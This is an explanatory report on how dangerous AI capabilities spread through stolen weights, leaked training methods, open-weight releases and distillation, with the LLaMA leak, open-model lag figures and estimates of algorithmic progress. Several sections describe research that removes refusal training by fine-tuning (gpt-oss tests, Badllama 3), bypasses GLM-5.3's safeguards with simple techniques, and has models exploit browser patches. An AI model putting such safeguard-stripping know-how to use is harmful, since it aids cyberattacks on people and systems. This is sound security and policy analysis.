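# Leaked AI Training Methods and Stolen Model Weights: How Dangerous Capabilities Spread

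## Two things that can leave an AI company: the model and the knowledge of how to build it

In AI policy, a dangerous capability is an AI system's ability to do something that could help someone cause severe harm, such as making a weapon of mass destruction or carrying out a major cyberattack. Companies that build the most capable systems usually offer them over the internet, where they can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers. Those controls don't work once the same capability exists on computers the company doesn't run. This can happen mainly when someone obtains the finished model, which is a file of numbers, or learns how the company made it and builds another. An intermediate route is to collect a model's answers and train a new model on them.

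Developers have begun to act on the possibility of such harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, describes several companies that added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. That is weaker evidence than showing that the models could help, and the review adds that it remains hard to tell how much material barriers still hold novices back. Dangerous abilities are also hard to separate from useful ones. A model that writes good software can help write malicious software, so what spreads is usually a capable general model or a method for making one.

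### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Building one takes compute, data and methods. Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in arithmetic operations, and developers get it from large numbers of specialised chips. The data are text, images, code and other material, much of it from the internet. The methods are what engineers know about turning chips and data into a working model.

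Nearly all such models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that records the connection's strength. Training sets the weights. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. For a large model, it repeats this process over billions or trillions of examples.

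Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and in doing so learns grammar, facts and much else. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. Post-training makes it more useful. Developers show it examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a reward strengthens whatever worked. The reward can come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Post-training needs less compute than pretraining but a lot of human labour, and it accounts for a growing share of recent improvement.

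A recent Chinese model went through both stages in public view. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes the newer model as a post-trained version of the older one. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro's weights online in early November. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a news item on a Chinese technology site, gives their number as 2.8 trillion. They fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes if rounded to half a byte each. A person can carry a disk that holds either version. Running the model is harder, since even the smaller file is far too big for a consumer graphics card.

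Copying a file of model weights costs almost nothing compared with creating it. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs a centre at the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models at the time. Once the weights existed, producing 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) usually cost less than half a cent.

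### What counts as know-how

It is harder to say where the knowledge of how to build a model is, or where it stops. RAND's term for a piece of it is an algorithmic insight. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, define this as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. They leave out weights, raw data and general machine-learning knowledge that is already public. They sort insights into three classes, according to when in a model's life they apply:

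- Training-time insights improve a model before or during its main training. One example concerns how to spend a fixed amount of compute: researchers found that a smaller model with more data often does better than a larger model with less.
- Post-training insights improve a base model that already exists. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then rewards the answers that people would prefer.
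- Inference and deployment insights concern running the finished model. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, so the text comes out sooner.

Many of these methods save compute. Researchers describe the saving in terms of effective compute, which is the amount of computation a developer performs multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the computation, a developer who adopts it can train as if it had twice as many chips. A country that cannot buy enough chips therefore has a strong reason to want another country's methods.

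### Using one model, or being able to build the next

Anyone with a model's weights and suitable computers can use its capabilities the same day. The company can no longer monitor the model's use, because the thief runs it elsewhere, and a little further training can remove the refusals that the company trained in. Besides the weights, a thief would need some compute, some understanding of machine learning, and perhaps details of the model's design that the weights do not reveal. Nevo called these needs small compared with producing the weights. That is fair, although running a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes a server full of data-centre chips.

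A method is only useful once someone applies it to a model, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone who had obtained the core technique before its inventors described it publicly would have had no model to run, but could have made any language model they later trained much more useful, and the advantage would have carried over into every later generation. RAND concludes that certain insights are in some respects more strategically valuable than any single model.

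RAND bases this conclusion on argument and did not try to measure how much particular thefts would harm the victim or help the thief. The conclusion also depends heavily on who obtains a stolen training recipe, because the recipe is of little use to someone without the compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. Such a person might still sell it to someone better equipped or use part of it to fill a specific gap.

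The model and the method are not fully separate. Someone with access to the weights can work out some of the techniques used to produce them, and a post-training method is quickly useful to anyone who already has a model to apply it to.

### Ways out of the company

The most obvious way for weights to leave a company is theft, either by an outsider who breaks into the servers or by an employee who copies the file. Nevo illustrated the risk from employees with a calculation. If 50 people can read the weights, and the company is 98% sure that each one is trustworthy, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%. The calculation treats each person's honesty as independent of everyone else's, and the 98% is only an illustration, but it shows why companies would want very few people to have access.

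As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because a skilled theft may never become public. In the SolarWinds attack, an espionage operation that began in 2019 and is widely attributed to Russia, the intruders had access to government and company networks for an estimated 14 months without being detected.

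Thieves can also steal methods, which often involve much less information than model weights. A photograph of a screen may be enough. Experts whom RAND consulted thought the transformer, the network design behind most current frontier models, was compact enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call.

Far more often, companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most releases leave out the training data and code, so outsiders get the model without full instructions for building it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long these models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. If that gap holds, someone who stole the best closed model would gain about three months over someone who waited for a free download. General scores are a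 poor guide to any one dangerous ability, though, so the gap there could be wider or narrower.

Developers can also release methods deliberately by publishing them. Researchers described both the transformer and reinforcement learning from human feedback in open papers. RAND illustrates its three classes almost entirely with published work, because secret methods can't be cited. Its catalogue is therefore useful for understanding what kinds of things a company might hide, but it is a poor guide to how much the hidden methods are worth.

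Staff who change jobs take methods with them, including tacit knowledge, which is skill gained by doing the work and hard to write down. They cannot take weights this way, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. RAND asked 20 specialists in AI and security which attackers could use which routes. The specialists rated former employees, and mundane failures such as exposed passwords, as feasible routes even for amateurs. They worried most about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal something in casual conversation or a conference talk. A count of real incidents might rank the routes differently from these expert ratings.

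Documents and code can also leak without anyone intending harm. RAND describes a hypothetical company in which a researcher asks a colleague how a training recipe depends on the data. The colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher saves it to a laptop. An attacker then only needs to break into the laptop or one of those people's accounts to get a recipe that might save hundreds of millions of dollars in compute.

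Outsiders can learn something about how a company built its model from the product it sells. Any user could see that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, existed and were good at mathematics. Response times and published test results can hint at a model's design. But a subtle training trick may leave no trace outsiders could notice.

Outsiders can also use distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Companies do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Someone with ordinary access to a rival's model can do it too, with or without permission. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. The student acquires some of the teacher's abilities but not its weights. Because distillation requires a stronger teacher, it cannot directly produce a model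 better than the best existing one.

### Who is on the receiving end

Rival developers and powerful states have, or can get, the chips, data and engineers to use almost any leaked training method, and they will still be using it several models later. Stolen weights also help them, and Nevo thought a theft might put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. But when they are competing to have the most capable models, a stolen model loses value as better ones appear.

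Small groups and individuals who cannot pay for pretraining have no use for a recipe for it, but a finished model gives them something they could never have built. Nevo's main concern was someone using a model "to do something terrible", and such a person would hardly care that the company had since released a better one. Only improved defences, such as fixing the software that the model could attack, would reduce the danger.

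Fine-tuning and prompting techniques are cheap and fairly simple to apply, so they suit people with few resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams or even individuals could use them to strengthen base models that anyone can download. An open-weight model and a leaked post-training method may be dangerous in combination, even if neither would have been much use to these people alone.

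How much a particular leak matters therefore depends on the answers to five questions:

1. What left? It might be a file of weights, a complete training recipe, a few sentences of advice or a large collection of a model's answers.
2. Who could use it? A leak to one competitor and a leak to everyone with an internet connection call for different worries.
3. What else did they need? The answer ranges from a rented server to a data centre with an experienced research team.
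4. How long did the advantage last? It ends when something better comes along or when others find the same idea independently. For some methods RAND expects this to take weeks, for others years.
5. Could anyone take it back? Websites can delete a published model, which stops many casual users, but copies that people have already downloaded stay in use and the developer cannot force a fix onto them. A method that has reached a rival's engineers is at least as hard to recall, although the rival may have its own reasons to keep it from spreading further.

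## When weights get out: the LLaMA leak of 2023 and today's open-weight models

### How LLaMA escaped

The best-known case of a developer losing control of model weights is LLaMA, a family of four language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta wanted academics to be able to study large models without building them, but it worried about misuse. It therefore sent the weights only to researchers whose individual applications it approved, under a licence that prohibited commercial use.

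Meta's researchers reported that the version of LLaMA with 13 billion weights beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most tests. Training the largest version, with 65 billion, took about three weeks on 2,048 data-centre chips. The resulting file was about 130 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a laptop's disk.

On 3 March, a week after the announcement, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the weights. BitTorrent is a system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's own LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth. There is no sign that anybody broke into Meta's systems. The company had sent the files to many outsiders, and a leak required only one of them to share a copy. Nevo's calculation about trusted employees applies here, with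 more people. If 200 people hold a file, and each has a 98% chance of keeping it private, the chance that none of them leaks it is under 2%.

Hobbyists soon had the models running on their own computers. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smaller models on an ordinary Apple laptop. It stored each weight in about four bits instead of sixteen, which shrank the smallest model from about 13 gigabytes to about 4 and made its answers only a little worse. Within days somebody ran that model, extremely slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card.

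LLaMA could continue a piece of text but was poor at following instructions. By 13 March researchers at Stanford had fixed this by training the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers produced by one of OpenAI's models. The result, Alpaca, cost less than $600 to make, including the data. At the end of the month a group led from Berkeley trained the 13-billion-weight version on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Training this model, Vicuna, cost about $300. To respect Meta's licence, the group published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, so running Vicuna also required LLaMA's weights, which anyone could get by then.

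Some of this would have happened without the leak, since Meta meant to reach university researchers. The leak gave access to everyone else, including people who would never have applied or whom Meta would have turned down.

Meta sent takedown notices, and GitHub removed a tool for downloading the weights, which made the files slightly harder to find. But BitTorrent has no central server to shut down, and every finished download was a complete copy that could run without contacting Meta. The licence still deterred companies, which Meta could sue, but it did little to deter anonymous users.

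In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had weighed the risks before releasing LLaMA. In July, Meta released Llama 2, which anyone could download and most businesses could use. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists two more open-weight models from the French company Mistral before the end of that year. The leaked weights therefore gave their holders an advantage for less than five months. They were never the best available either, because OpenAI began selling access to the far stronger GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. LLaMA made spam cheaper to write, but it was too weak to help anyone much with a weapon or a major cyberattack, which is probably why such a complete leak did so little visible damage.

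### What a holder of weights can do

A weights file includes none of the controls that a company applies to its online service. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the loss of these controls as permanent once a developer releases the weights.

The effects of refusal training remain in a copy of the weights. In this training, the developer shows the model examples of harmful requests and rewards it for declining, which changes how the model responds but mostly leaves its knowledge in place. Anyone who has the weights can therefore train the model to comply instead.

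Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become with further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. The model stopped refusing almost entirely, and its scores on general tests held up. OpenAI then went further than most thieves could and trained it to be as good as possible at two dangerous subjects, using biology tasks with web access and practice hacking contests. The altered model still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had been selling since April. The refusals had therefore offered very little protection, and the danger depended on the model's underlying capabilities. OpenAI wanted to publish the model, so it had an interest in finding that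 the altered version scored below o3. Outside researchers have also found that refusals offer little protection.

Removing the safety training also takes little time or computing power. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Dmitrii Volkov removed it from two versions of Meta's Llama 3 with a single data-centre chip. This took one minute for the version with 8 billion weights and 30 minutes for the one with 70 billion. If one person does this and posts the altered weights, others can download them without repeating the work.

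Some models' safeguards can be bypassed even without retraining. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against the safeguarded versions of Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, but AISI had a similar experience with other open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers asked again.

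### What the holder still lacks

Today's largest open models are far bigger than LLaMA was. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.5 terabytes, so just holding them in memory requires about eight data-centre chips with roughly 200 gigabytes each. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, this limits the model mainly to organisations with substantial equipment, although some developers have run it on clusters of consumer graphics cards.

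This is less of an obstacle to attacking one company, which takes a single copy of a model running for a while, than to serving millions of customers, which takes a fleet of such machines. When AISI had models attack a simulated company network, a long attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, Z.ai's earlier model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their makers' prices, compared with about $85 for two closed Claude models. A thief couldn't pay for access to a stolen closed model at such prices, because no reputable cloud company would sell it. The thief would have to rent or own the chips.

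The hardware barrier also falls with time. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

Running a model also takes software. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes what Moonshot published alongside K3's weights: a technical report, fast low-level programs for the chips, a library for passing data between them and tools for running AI agents. Someone who copied only the weights of a closed model would have none of this and would have to work out the network's design and write the code to run it. That work would delay a state with good engineers and might stop a lone criminal altogether. LLaMA's leakers didn't have to do it because Meta had already published the code.

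Weights also don't include what someone would need to build the next model. The leaked LLaMA files let people adapt Meta's model for a few hundred dollars, but those who wanted to rebuild it from scratch worked from Meta's paper. In April 2023 a project called RedPajama followed the paper's description to assemble a similar collection of training text, and a Berkeley team used it to train new models of the same design. This work required the published method and the teams' own compute, neither of which came from the leaked weights.

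### The record of theft

No confirmed theft of model weights appears to have surfaced in the year since Bengio and colleagues reported that they knew of none. The closest case is a pair of break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that a criminal group took billing information and digital credentials in the first break-in. In the second, intruders got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines and reached customers' datasets and "other AI-related data", a phrase too vague to confirm that weights were stolen. Still, companies like Fireworks hold copies of models for others, and the security of those copies depends on the companies' suppliers as well as the companies themselves.

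In two older incidents, smaller models that were not at the frontier became public because people who had the files gave them away. In October 2022, intruders broke into the systems of NovelAI, which sells an image generator, and its models were soon circulating on BitTorrent. In January 2024, a language model appeared online, and its users didn't know where it came from until Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, explained that an employee of one of Mistral's customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older model.

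The record is seriously biased, because a state that stole a leading model would want to keep it to itself. The lack of known cases is decent evidence only that no one has stolen a frontier model and published it.

### Stolen weights and published ones

Lawful publication reaches far more people than a quiet theft would, including defenders. Security teams can run an open model on their own machines without sending private code to anyone. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an agent running on OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that whatever stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos, who heads the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because attackers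 adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, for example, can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

A publisher also chooses when to release a model and which version to release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its controls. Tests that Fasano and colleagues ran a month later suggest that the delay did little to improve the safeguards, but the public at least knew the model was coming. A thief gives no notice and may copy an internal version that has never had refusal training.

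### How far the free models trail

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag, which Raschka put at 93 days, was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model arrives. Of the earlier releases that Raschka measured, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at publication, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

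Other groups use different tests and mostly find longer lags. Epoch AI averages over the leading open models since January 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests on GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch AI's hacking index to GLM-5.3. AISI gives models 70 short security problems and also tests them in simulated computer networks. One network has about 20 machines and requires a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. The networks have no active defenders, so success there does not guarantee success against a well-run company. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) repeats the exercise on new networks.

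| Who measured, and when | Open model | Ability | How much earlier closed models had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
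| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 months |

"Three to seven months" is a fair summary, but the true lag may well be longer. Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 tests and puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret ones. All the estimates also measure the lag from when a closed model becomes available to outsiders, and as Raschka points out, the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

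General scores could be badly misleading about hacking ability. Kimi K3 looked only 95 days behind on the general index that Raschka used. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that the model scored 32.2% on a British and American government hacking test, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. In April 2026, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and in July AISI would not predict whether open models could follow. The gap then closed fast, and by December K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three of AISI's new networks.

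### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

Moonshot had tried to prevent some of that. Before publishing K3.1 Pro, it removed hacking material from the model's training text and reinforcement-learning exercises but kept general programming. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

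Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts by comparing the model with a similar version trained without them. On a test of finding and exploiting flaws in real software, the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the published one 81%. On the same test, the older Kimi K3 scored 33.3% and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The filter therefore kept K3.1 Pro below an existing open model, roughly as Moonshot had promised, but K3.1 Pro still scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3.

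This is probably because breaking software mostly requires understanding it. A model that gets much better at reading code, using tools and sticking with a long task will get better at finding flaws, even if it is never trained on attacks. Filtering should work better where the danger lies in specific facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed texts that could help with biological weapons before training models of 6.9 billion weights, then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with ordinary safety training. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool, and 6.9 billion weights is tiny by current standards.

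K3.1 Pro's scores raise another problem for open release. Moonshot published K3's weights in July, when the model looked weak at hacking. Within three months, further post-training had raised the same model's score from 33.3% to 90.5% in the uncut version. Few others could have paid for so much training. But testing a model at release shows only what it can do then, and people can still apply methods invented later to the published weights.

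### Does theft matter if an equal model will soon be free?

If a free model will match the best closed one in three to seven months, guarding weights is hardly worth the expense for preventing much ordinary misuse. A fraudster who wants convincing emails gains almost nothing from stolen weights, because downloadable models already write well enough and are easier to run. The same is true for anyone who only needs last year's capabilities or can wait a few months for newer ones. The 2023 LLaMA leak fits this argument well, since the model was second-rate when it leaked and Meta released a better one for free that summer.

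The argument is much weaker for a model whose developer has held it back because of a new ability. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help. From April 2026 it gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3, which had comparable skills and weak safeguards, became free to download at the end of August. The delay lasted less than five months and was useful only because of what defenders did in that time. A thief who had copied Mythos Preview in April could have searched the same software for vulnerabilities while defenders were still repairing it.

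A few months is a long time in that contest. Firefox is open-source software, so attackers can read its programmers' repairs before users receive the update, and learn from them where the hole was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. If attackers can exploit the gap between a repair and its delivery, a private lead of several months is much more useful to them.

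A model can also be stolen before its release. Suppose a company keeps a new model to itself for three months, and open models catch up four months after it goes on sale. Someone who steals it on the first day has it for seven months before open models match it, and defenders may not know about the theft in all that time. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, but after a secret theft, the thief already has the model's capabilities during that time.

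The argument that a stolen model's equivalent will soon be free also depends on developers continuing to publish everything they can build. Moonshot, a leading open developer, already holds some abilities back through filtering. If others do the same, the free equivalent of a stolen model may match its general ability but lack the dangerous abilities a malicious thief wanted. The unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro would itself be worth stealing. Governments may intervene too. In October 2026, according to AsiaOne, China proposed rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities. The rules were still a draft, and it is unclear how they would treat open weights. If they stopped the most dangerous releases, the gap would widen for the abilities where theft matters most.

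Nearly all of this evidence concerns hacking, where defenders can repair the software, and AISI warns against applying its figures to other abilities. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would be a harder case, because a vaccine takes much longer to produce and distribute than a browser update, and one successful use during the months of exclusive access might be enough to cause serious harm. The later release of a free equivalent would extend the same danger to many more people, and would not justify having guarded the first model carelessly.

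## How much a training method is worth: measurements of algorithmic progress

The value of a stolen model is fairly clear because it works immediately and stays useful until an equally good model is free. A stolen method is harder to value, since it has no effect until someone uses it to train or improve a model. Researchers address this by converting methods into effective compute.

A developer's effective compute is E = C × A, where C is the compute it uses for training and A is the efficiency of its methods compared with some starting point. Researchers call the growth of A algorithmic progress. The name is slightly misleading, since A also rises when developers find better training data.

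### The first estimate for language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) produced the figure that most later work, including RAND's, starts from. Its dataset covers more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023. For 231 of them, it includes the release date, the number of weights, the amount of training text, and how well the model predicted the next word in standard samples of Wikipedia articles and newspaper stories.

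Earlier research had found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model and its training text grow:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the error, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of text, and a, b, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the data. Ho and colleagues also assumed that new methods make each weight and each word of text more effective by a steady percentage every year. Under this assumption, a model from 2022 behaves like a model from 2018 with more weights and more text. They tried about 90 versions of this formula and tested each one by predicting the error of models they had left out of the fit. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the rates for weights and text together give the rate for compute.

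By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A year of progress therefore multiplied A by about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. People usually round the figure to three. If the trend held over the nine years to 2023, methods improved about 22,000-fold. Compute grew about a million-fold in that time, so extra compute contributed more than better methods.

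Nobody has observed a gain of 22,000, though. Ho and colleagues found no gain even half that size in their data, and they warned that recent methods might do little for small models. Anson Ho, who led the study with Tamay Besiroglu, later criticised the estimate more severely in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given moment, which is plainly untrue and a problem for anyone trying to estimate what a secret method is worth. Because of this, Ho says, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the formula implies. With updated data, he now puts the range for the 2024 estimate at 1.5 to 64 times a year.

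### Estimates since 2024

Later estimates run from about 1.6 to 60 times a year, partly because researchers have measured different things.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of using models rather than training them. They combined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with scores on tests of science, mathematics and software repair. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. To remove the effect of competition, they looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can host, so hosts can't mark up prices much. After they also divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining decline was about threefold a year.

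This threefold figure does not confirm the 2024 one, although the two match. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critique from February 2026, points out that one is for training and the other is for running a finished model, and that distillation probably explains most of the second.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives much higher estimates. For each level of test score, Scher found the models that had reached it with the least training compute so far and fitted a trend line to them. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year at the median level, and about 60-fold in a weighted average. Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Commenters objected that newer models are better tuned to the tests and that reasoning models shift some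 of their compute from training to use. Scher forecast a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Scher measured how fast followers catch up. A follower can train on a stronger model's answers and already knows that the result is possible, so catching up should take fewer resources than getting there first. The catch-up rate is more relevant for judging how fast a dangerous ability spreads, but it is weaker evidence of how much the leader's own methods have improved.

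Two recent experiments gave much lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using a published recipe and a published text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain over the period, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. When data and recipes were measured jointly, the gain was 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), found a gain of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed.

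Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold total to individual inventions. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1-fold a year, and that gain applies only to developers with very large computers.

| Estimate | What it measures | Years covered | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute to reach a given error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
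| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | The same, rebuilt from separate inventions | 2012–2023 | 2.1× at large scale |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a model with a given score, without hardware gains | 2024–2025 | About 3× |
| Scher | Compute followers need to match a given score | 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |
| Patel and Han | Compute to reach a given score, small models only | 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
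| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess, 2026) | All training, including post-training | Recent years | 10× (2× to 50×) |

A threefold efficiency gain per year is a reasonable estimate for large-scale pretraining, and tenfold is plausible when post-training is included. Ho admits that the tenfold estimate might change from one day to the next. Most of the data end in 2025 or earlier, so these estimates would miss any speed-up since then.

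### Stealing the methods or stealing the model

Suppose a leading company has 100 times as much compute as a rival, and its methods are one year ahead, which makes them 3 times as efficient. The leader's effective compute is then 100 × 3 = 300 times the rival's.

If all the leader's methods leak, the rival's efficiency rises to 3 and the leader's advantage in effective compute shrinks from a factor of 300 to a factor of 100. Abilities grow roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase brings a similar improvement. The leak therefore closes only about a fifth of the gap in abilities (log 3 ÷ log 300). The rival also has to train a new model before it gains anything.

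If the rival steals the weights instead, it immediately has a model that took 300 units of effective compute to make, which closes the whole gap for that model. The rival's own compute and methods are still at 1, apart from whatever its engineers can learn by studying the weights, so the next model it trains will be as far behind as it would have been without the theft.

The one-fifth figure depends heavily on the figure of 100. The table shows how much of the gap a complete leak of methods would close for rivals with more or less compute, using low, middle and high values for a one-year lead.

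| Leader's compute compared with the rival's | Lead worth 1.6× | Lead worth 3× | Lead worth 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 times | 40% | 61% | 77% |
| 10 times | 17% | 32% | 50% |
| 100 times | 9% | 19% | 33% |
| 10,000 times | 5% | 11% | 20% |

Methods account for more than half the gap whenever the leader's advantage in methods is a larger factor than its advantage in compute. They therefore explain nearly all of the gap between two companies with similar data centres. A state with half the leader's chips would also gain a great deal from the leader's methods, but a small group with a ten-thousandth of the compute would gain little even from a complete leak.

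The leader may also be less than a year ahead. If its lead is four months, its methods are equivalent to having 1.4 times as much compute at the middle rate of progress, and the leak closes only about 7% of the gap for the rival with a hundredth of the leader's compute.

### How fast each prize loses value

Leading developers keep advancing while a rival uses what it stole. Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses more cautious figures, with chips improving 1.5-fold a year for the same money, spending on them growing 2.5-fold and methods improving threefold. Together these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which the paper rounds down to 10.

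Suppose that both the leader and the rival in the example grow at this tenfold rate, and that the theft happens only once.

| Time since the theft | Stolen model against the leader's newest | Stolen model against the rival's own best | Gain from stolen methods if the rival only gets them early | Gain from stolen methods if the rival builds on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Equal | 300 times ahead | 3× | 3× |
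| 6 months | 3 times behind | 95 times ahead | 1.7× | 3× |
| 1 year | 10 times behind | 30 times ahead | None | 3× |
| 2 years | 100 times behind | 3 times ahead | None | 3× |

A stolen model is badly outdated within a year for a rival that wants to lead the field. It stays useful for longer to someone who only wants its capabilities, because the rival's own models would take about two and a half years to match it.

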